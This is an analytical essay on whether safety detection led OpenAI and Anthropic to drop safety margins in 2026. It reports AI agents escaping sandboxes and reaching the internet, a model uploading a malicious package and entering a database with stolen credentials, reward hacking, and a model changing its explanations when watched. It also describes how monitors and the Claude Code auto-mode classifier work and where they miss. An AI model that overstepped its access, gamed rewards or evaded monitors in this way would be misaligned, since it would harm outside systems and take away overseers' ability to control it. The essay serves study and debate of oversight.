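OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, but did not announce this until 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. It had blocked the training environments' internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the faults and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before it resumed training.

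OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* presents this work as containment. OpenAI justified resuming on the grounds that it had repaired faults and made the environment harder to escape, not on new evidence that the models would no longer try to escape. It also took some reassurance from its monitors, saying it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from the monitors, though this does not rule out a more difficult route.

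On 22 October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

### Anthropic's training environments

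Anthropic slowed down several times in 2026 without saying so at the time. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reports that in February the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic noticed this in the model's replies and code comments, not in its activations.

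In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. Its teams were creating environments faster than they could check them for tasks that rewarded cheating. During the freeze they flagged more than 10% of the environments for various faults and reinstated those only after repairing them. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

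The longest pauses followed incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Meanwhile, it built a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, and alerts a person. Anthropic modified the classifier for use in training, to avoid rewarding the model for evading it.

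By the end of August, most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained paused, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic said some of these were waiting for a manual review and others for an updated version of the classifier.

Anthropic lifted the pause where it considered the detector good enough and kept it where the detector needed more work. Detection therefore seems to have affected the decision, which makes this unusually good evidence for one part of the margin claim. But the detector monitored actions. The training also resumed with a safeguard that it had lacked before the pause, so the case doesn't suggest that total risk ended up as high as before.

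### What the release assessment missed

The July incidents are also relevant to the June 2026 release of Claude Mythos 5. At the time, Anthropic reported little misaligned behaviour in the model after an assessment that drew partly on interpretability. In a later investigation, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

Mythos 5 was doing a hacking exercise and had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it repeatedly called the environment a simulation. When researchers later reran parts of the episode with stronger hints that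 the environment was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

As critics would expect, an audit had reassured Anthropic about a model that turned out to be capable of serious misconduct. However, the misconduct occurred in a test without the released models' cyber safeguards, so wider access did not cause it. Anthropic had also reported in June that the model sometimes took reckless actions, but it underestimated how far the model would go.

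Companies usually run cyber evaluations without such safeguards to measure what a model can do. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack too. So at both companies, some of the most serious known incidents happened after staff had removed a safety margin to measure danger, not because a clean result had made it seem unnecessary.

Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The results depended heavily on what each monitor read.

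| Monitor | What it examines | Result on the three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| New live blocking monitors | Attempts to probe or leave the test environment | Catch these behaviours reliably |
| Cyber classifiers of Claude Fable 5 | Inputs and outputs | Would have blocked all three |
| Auto-mode classifier | The user's messages and the agent's commands | Would have blocked two |
| New offline monitors for sabotage and recklessness | Mainly written reasoning | Would have missed Mythos 5 and caught the others |

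The offline monitor missed the most worrying case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake in July, when they described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models' outputs had expressed a belief that they were in a simulation.

After the event, interpretability evidence played a small part in increasing Anthropic's concern. Analyses of Mythos 5's activations weakly suggested that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it. This agreed with the reruns, and Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task.

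### A classifier in place of human approval

The clearest case of a developer replacing a safety margin with a detector is Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with AI agents. By default, it used to ask the user to approve every command and file change, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called "purposefully conservative". Auto mode instead lets a classifier approve actions in the user's place. It launched on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). On 14 August, it became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans, and in October the company announced that it would extend this to most Claude apps.

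The classifier is a language model that judges actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, some actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project folder, go ahead without a check. For most others, including shell commands and web requests, a fast filter decides whether to allow or block the action, and leans towards blocking. If the filter blocks an action, the classifier checks it again, this time reasoning before it decides. The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve something dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

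This is action monitoring, not interpretability or chain-of-thought monitoring. A separate detector, which Anthropic calls a probe, scans what the agent reads for planted instructions, but it does not replace the user's approval.

In March, Anthropic reported that the full system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones. The 17% represents about nine misses in 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The fast filter alone had missed only 6.6% of dangerous actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Anthropic accepted more missed dangerous actions in return for far fewer interruptions. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that the system misses considerably more than Anthropic reported, partly because it does not check some file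 edits.

Whether auto mode increases risk depends on how carefully people would have checked the commands themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company inserted one clearly dangerous command into each tester's programming session. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

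On these figures, human approval lets through almost eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier does. Agents would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as before for the extra activity to cancel the benefit. Anthropic says that business users of auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review. If dangerous attempts also rose by 25%, the number that got through would still fall by 84%, so risk compensation would offset only a small part of the benefit.

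The estimate may be too favourable. Paid testers have less reason to be careful with somebody else's code than programmers have with their own. Auto mode also encourages people to leave agents running for hours, which could make dangerous attempts more frequent or more harmful in ways that a count of pull requests does not capture. Evidence from real use agrees with the experiment but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode, though the people who chose auto mode may have differed from those who approved actions manually.

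Auto mode could leave careful users worse off. A programmer who catches 95 of 100 dangerous commands would let five through, compared with eleven for the classifier in the experiment. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. It had designed the feature mainly for people who were skipping approval altogether. Five months later it made auto mode the default, although users can switch back and the company still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes.

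The case supports the third step of the margin claim, because Anthropic cited the detector's performance as a reason to remove routine human approval. For typical users, the evidence counts against the claim that total risk stayed the same or rose. Human approval had provided less safety than it appeared to, since most people were approving commands without much thought.

### Releases that developers held back

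Better detection also led developers to restrict their models. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected users after tests of the model's cyber capabilities, not its goals.

In late September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had cited good results on the same property to reassure people about GPT-6 Astra. Its decision to cancel a release over a bad result suggests that it was not using such tests only for show. The reported tests examined behaviour, so this case also provides little evidence about interpretability.

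Anthropic added another safety margin in late November when it paused general releases of new advanced models. Government restrictions, such as those on Claude Fable 5, are much weaker evidence about the dynamic, because the developer did not choose them.

### Competing explanations

Developers may have removed each margin for reasons other than reassuring results from a detector. Competition or the prospect of revenue may have made them unwilling to wait. They may have added safeguards that do not depend on detection, or correctly judged that the margin was no longer needed. The table compares what is known about each.

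| Margin removed | Main detection method | Commercial or competitive reason | Evidence that the decision was sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on OpenAI's long-running model | Monitoring of actions | Faster research inside the company | No serious circumvention seen in the first weeks |
| Hold on OpenAI's largest run (28 August) | White-box classifiers, then reasoning and actions | Training of future Astra models | Doubtful for containment, given the September escape |
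| OpenAI's second pause (1 October) | Tests of containment, with monitoring | Further training and internal use | Repairs not confirmed by outsiders |
| Pause on Anthropic's training environments | Monitoring of actions | Training of future Claude models | Some riskier environments stayed paused |
| Human approval in Claude Code | Monitoring of actions | More output and longer tasks for customers | Fewer dangerous commands get through for typical users |

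Commercial pressure was present in every case, so its presence alone explains little. OpenAI said its new security measures had brought great cost and delays to its research. Its agents had also become part of daily work, and OpenAI reported that by mid-August the median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 worth of computing a day on them. A company that depends on its models to build the next ones loses research time as well as revenue when it restricts the current ones.

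However, Anthropic left some environments paused, and OpenAI kept a few smaller experimental runs on hold after restarting the largest. If competition alone explained the restarts, both developers should have resumed everything as soon as they could. OpenAI's decision to resume its most valuable run first fits commercial priorities, but that run may also have been the first to receive the engineering work it needed. OpenAI said it was prioritizing safety and alignment work in the move to more secure environments.

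New safeguards explain the restarts better than a belief that the models had become harmless. Both companies added isolation and monitoring before they resumed, and Fortune (2026) noted how similar their new monitoring tools were. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* still listed sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring among the company's protections. The developers replaced a pause with other precautions, and whether that was a good decision depends on how well those precautions work on the next model.

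The explanations are also compatible. Commercial pressure gives a company a reason to end a pause, and a new detector gives its safety staff a reason to agree. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who argued that pacing means allowing enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, not waiting for a fixed period. On that view, a pause should end when the evidence is good enough, which is risky if the company setting that standard is in a hurry to end the pause.

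The September escape showed that OpenAI's containment was weaker than its August return to large-scale training implied. The public accounts do not identify the escaped model as part of the restarted run, so we cannot conclude that the restart caused the breach. OpenAI responded by pausing again, which let it recover the safety margin it had given up. That might not have been possible after a public release, or after a model had copied itself elsewhere.

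Competition can remove a safety margin even when no detector is involved, as the end of Anthropic's pause pledge showed. No documented case fits the pure form of the critics' argument, in which a developer examines a model's internals, finds nothing, and drops a precaution for that reason. The 28 August restart comes closest, but the white-box tool there was part of a new safeguard.

### Cases that outsiders do not see

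The lack of such a case is weak evidence that none exists. Companies choose most of what they disclose, and some decisions are much more likely to become public than others. An attack on another company's systems is hard to keep quiet, and a pause can improve a developer's reputation. But if a team shortens a round of testing because a white-box check found nothing, the release happens on time and there is no event to report.

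This could mislead outsiders. Suppose, using invented numbers, that clean white-box results led developers to shorten 40 delays and bad results led them to impose 10 pauses. If one in 20 of the shortened delays and eight of the 10 pauses became public, outsiders would see two cases of relaxation and eight of restraint. They would conclude that detection mostly restrains developers, when relaxation was actually four times as common as restraint.

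The bias can also favour critics. When an interpretability team finds a fault early and engineers repair it, people outside the company may never hear about it. Anthropic's February rollback and April freeze became public only at the end of August, after other incidents had drawn attention to its training. Without those incidents, these two cases of restraint might have remained unknown.

Delays in disclosure also distort counts of pauses. For three weeks in October, people who relied on OpenAI's announcements would have thought that its most advanced training was still paused, and a count based on those announcements would have included a pause that had already ended.

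Companies do not always know about incidents involving their own models. Anthropic's first search for unauthorised internet access covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a group of transcripts that included a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company found it in August while gathering material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude took a closer look at 9.2 million selected by an initial scan. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. OpenAI reviewed its own records after the Hugging Face attack and, based on what it found, notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

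Outside investigators can correct some of this if companies give them access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave evaluators access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. This helps establish how risky the agents are, but a study of safety margins would also need records of the companies' decisions. METR's later agreement with Anthropic goes further in one respect by letting employees share confidential information about the four incidents. An investigator with similar access to release decisions could look for uneventful cases in which a company shortened a planned delay after a clean result.

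## What insiders and critics report

People who have worked at an AI company may know about decisions that have no public record, such as managers cutting testing short after a good result. Several safety staff left OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 and publicly explained why. Most talked about the size of the risks or how fast their employer was moving, and very few talked about what the company did with its safety findings.

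### The writer of OpenAI's safety reports

David Robinson probably knows more about those findings than most people. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the drafting of its current scaling policy, the Preparedness Framework, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. In early October 2026 he explained his resignation in an Atlantic essay that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length. Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience of making aeroplanes fly safely or keeping nuclear reactors from melting down.

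Robinson mainly criticised iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system, watching what goes wrong and then strengthening the safeguards. In an NPR interview, transcribed in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said that this had worked well for chatbots, but that agents acting in the world need far more rigour and redundancy. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as saying that OpenAI's approach to safety "starts with unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise".

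Critics of interpretability imagine a developer that waits for a clean result from a detector before going ahead, but the company Robinson describes goes ahead and fixes problems afterwards. It has few precautions to drop after a clean result, so a test can only slow it down. His description may already have been a little out of date, since OpenAI had paused training and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before his essay appeared. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down".

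Robinson does not describe OpenAI dropping a precaution because a test had found nothing, either in his interview with Ezra Klein or in the passages of his essay that the press quoted. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports his argument that current tests cannot guarantee that a model will behave safely after deployment. He also told Klein that alignment is a science problem, not an engineering problem, because "we don't know how" to solve it. Robinson was in charge of writing OpenAI's safety reports, and his argument implies that a reassuring report would not have given executives proof that a model was safe.

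Mowshowitz says Robinson was the lead writer of the system card for GPT-6 Astra. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that misaligned outcomes in one internal OpenAI test of computer use fell from 18.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% with Astra. But OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, and that the model had begun to recognise when someone was watching and change its explanations in response.

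The second finding could cancel much of the first. If monitors caught 90% of the older model's misaligned outcomes but only half of Astra's, for example, the older model would produce 1.9 unnoticed misaligned outcomes per 100 tasks and Astra 1.7. Total misaligned outcomes would have fallen by 82%, but unnoticed ones by only 10%.

OpenAI published unfavorable findings as well as favorable ones. A company that wanted its safety reports only for publicity would have had little reason to do that. OpenAI also released the model. Mowshowitz thinks the system card should have alarmed anyone who read it carefully.

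Robinson's essay started an argument among people who had worked with the idea of iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, regretted helping to spread it. He still thinks companies should learn from experience what they cannot learn any other way. But he objects to "giving license to sloppiness", when a company ships a product with flaws it already knows about and learns nothing from it. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon replied that iterative deployment had been a massive success. roon argued that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, people will have learned this through iterative deployment.

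Among these insiders, Brundage comes closest to describing safety as a cover for scaling, but he is talking about a general principle for releasing models, not a test result.

### Other people who left

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems much smarter than people, resigned in 2024. He complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2025). If he was right, safety work probably had too little influence at OpenAI to have persuaded its leaders to go ahead with scaling, though it could still have improved the company's image.

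Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team until February 2026. In a farewell letter quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Tech Brew (2026) reports that he felt constant pressure to set aside what matters most. Sharma did not say why he was leaving, so it is unclear whether he was referring to a decision about a model.

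The most alarming warnings are even less relevant to the margin claim, because they don't show whether a company relied too heavily on an audit. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and then at the British government's AI safety institute, put the chance of human extinction from smarter-than-human AI at around 50%. Jacob Coxon made a similar prediction when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

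Mowshowitz, who talks to staff at several laboratories, offers second-hand evidence of the overconfidence critics worry about. He credits Anthropic with a better safety culture than its rivals, but has met people there who expect to muddle through because they think the company is better run. In his account, their confidence comes from pride in the company's operations, and he doesn't connect it with interpretability.

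### The case that safety work gives cover

The best-documented example of concern for safety helping to drive scaling began in 2017, when one of Dario Amodei's teams at OpenAI started developing a way to train AI systems on human feedback. Amodei wanted to use it on a language model good enough to discuss human values, but the company's first language model was too limited. According to a book on OpenAI by the journalist Karen Hao, he and Alec Radford, who had built that model, trained larger ones. Although OpenAI had warned that its next model, GPT-2, could be dangerous, Amodei argued that the company should scale up as fast as possible but not release the result immediately. Some colleagues preferred to scale more gradually.

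Amodei later founded Anthropic with several people who had worked with him on scaling these models. Critics argue that safety gave this group a reason to build powerful systems sooner. The group had thought that progress was inevitable, and that a careful team in the lead would have time to make its models safe. The critics reply that no other company was about to build such systems. Google's executives did not invest heavily in large language models until ChatGPT alarmed them, and Chinese companies followed later still. Training on human feedback also helped turn language models into products. Anthropic promised to put safety first, and people in the AI safety community invested in it and encouraged engineers to apply.

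Much of this argument depends on how long other companies would have taken, which nobody can know. The critics also weaken it by saying that any company first to market would have trained its models to behave acceptably, because customers and governments would have demanded it. They say this to show that the safety researchers achieved little for safety. But if other companies would have done similar work anyway, that work cannot have made the products arrive much sooner. The early decision to build GPT-3 is more likely to have done so.

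Amodei expected a lead in capability to give safety researchers more time, so that decision is an example of a developer scaling in the hope of better safety later, rather than because of a reassuring test result. OpenAI also planned to keep one safety margin, the delay before release.

Sebastian Mallaby, author of a book about DeepMind, sees a similar history at each of the leading laboratories. In Persuasion's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, he recalls that DeepMind's two scientific founders met at a lecture on safety. Elon Musk and Sam Altman then discussed OpenAI as a safer alternative to DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was not safe enough. Mallaby does not accuse them of bad faith. He thinks they are like most people, who are both excited and scared by new technology and usually go ahead. On his account, worry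 about safety has repeatedly led people to found another competitor, and this did not require anyone to misuse a safety finding.

### What defenders of safety work reply

Defenders answer that companies would scale with or without safety research, and that researchers inside them can at least stop some dangerous releases. For example, researchers had raised problems with GPT-6.1 Astra before its release was cancelled, according to Mediafax's *Un responsabil cu siguranța de la OpenAI a demisionat*, which relays reporting by the Guardian.

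Robinson's experience suggests a limit to this influence. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he felt he should have stayed to fight for a different culture, but thought changing it was next to impossible at the speed the company was moving. Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate*, citing Business Insider, adds that his team was so busy developing and testing systems that it had very little time for larger changes. A safety team may therefore be able to stop one release but not change how the company prepares the next.

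Rob Wiblin hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, the organisation whose job listings Ellen criticised in his letter. He thinks staff have influence because companies fear that employees will see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to hire and keep talented people. He wants more employees to object loudly, and some to resign and speak out. This works only if employees know what the safety teams have found, and Anthropic made that harder when it stopped promising its full risk report to all staff with regular clearance.

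Another reply is that safety findings give governments the evidence they need to regulate. How useful that evidence is depends on who has to prove what. Wiblin describes a draft federal law that Anthropic had circulated privately. Under the draft, the government could halt a model's training only if the commerce secretary took a detailed case to a single court in Washington. The government would have to establish an imminent risk, explain how and when the model could cause catastrophic harm, and prove that no milder measure would work. The order would expire after 45 days, and renewing it would require proving the whole case again.

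In its 2023 policy, Anthropic expected to need to make an affirmative case that its most dangerous models were safe. The draft law would instead put the burden of proof on the government, so better interpretability could help only the side that wanted to stop, by providing evidence the court would accept. Whether a method restrains developers or reassures them may therefore depend more on who has the burden of proof than on how good the method is.

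Wiblin accepts that Anthropic had a reason to limit federal power, because some officials in the Trump administration were extremely hostile to the company. He suggests letting state attorneys general bring cases too. After public criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the section that overrides state laws, but when Wiblin wrote, it had not offered to let states halt training on their own.

### Calls for a slower pace

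Companies and their staff have also used the dangers of AI to argue for restraint. In July 2026, employees of AI laboratories published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI reported that he proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators without waiting for others. Shapira notes in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* that Amodei added a caveat about China and called for controls on chips.

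Tom's Hardware reports that Altman and Musk agreed with the proposal. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, called Amodei's concerns a "distraction" and said that if AI experiments had become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down".

This fits poorly with the view that companies use safety research only to justify going faster. But it is weak evidence in favour of interpretability, because Amodei's essay appeared after a summer in which AI agents had broken into real computer systems, and those incidents were much more visible than any finding about a model's internals.

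Sceptics suspect a commercial motive. Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the timing was "very suspicious", because Chinese open-weight models were undercutting American companies on price. A Mozilla report in September had estimated that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Max von Thun, who directs Open Markets Institute Europe, warned against letting companies form a "safety cartel". Both also believe much of the concern about safety is genuine.

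An industry-wide limit would suit both a company that was sincerely worried and one that wanted to protect its lead, so a company's support for such a limit is weak evidence of its motives. Restraints that rivals do not share are better evidence. Anthropic has promised to admit outside evaluators, although this does not slow development by itself, and both companies lost research time during their pauses. Self-interest may also explain some of the opposition, since Nvidia sells more chips when AI companies expand quickly. Newton (2026), in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, calls the laboratories "lousy messengers" on safety but thinks it would be foolish to ignore them.

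### How far to trust the witnesses

An insider can report what people said in a meeting or which warnings they ignored. Motives are harder to establish, because even someone who was in the room would have to guess what an executive would have done without a clean audit.

Robinson's position gave him good access to findings, but it is less clear how much access he had to decisions. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* points out that he is neither a programmer nor a data scientist, and that his team explained the builders' work to the public. According to the article, he is a valuable witness partly because he came from outside the community that worries about AI catastrophe and joined OpenAI sceptical of both the enthusiasts and the pessimists. The article also raises the possibility that after three years he had absorbed some of the company's assumptions.

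People who resign in protest are not a representative sample of safety staff, because those who think the work is going well tend to stay and have less reason to write essays about it. Publicity can also raise doubts about someone who speaks out. Robinson hired a public relations firm to handle the attention, according to Playtech, though he said the decision to speak was entirely his own. Some people have accused departing staff of coordinating their resignations to encourage government intervention, which the staff deny.

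Employees who stay have reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for what Mint reports were policy violations involving sensitive information. Wiblin found the reasons they say they were given weak and probably pretextual, but he also mentions that OpenAI later claimed a larger, unspecified breach of trust. Either way, the dismissals give their former colleagues a reason to be careful about what they disclose. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI publicly called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct", which is significant because he had more to lose by agreeing than by saying nothing.

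Outside auditors depend on the companies too. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, the host, Nathan Labenz, says he has long heard from auditors that nothing can matter more to them than being invited back. Mowshowitz, his guest, is less worried, because users soon expose a flattering evaluation. If a system card describes a model as honest and the model lies constantly, he says, people will complain online within 48 hours. That is a good answer for faults that appear in everyday use, but users may not discover a rare or well-hidden flaw for months, and such flaws are the main reason for examining a model's internals.

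A survey could reach people who neither resign nor speak in public, but nobody appears to have published a survey of AI researchers on whether safety work speeds up deployment. A general question about this would mostly measure what they think of their employers. It would be more useful to ask people who took part in particular release decisions which precautions the company had planned, which results they saw, and what they believe would have happened without those results. Researchers could then compare anonymous answers from current and former staff to see how much the two groups differ.
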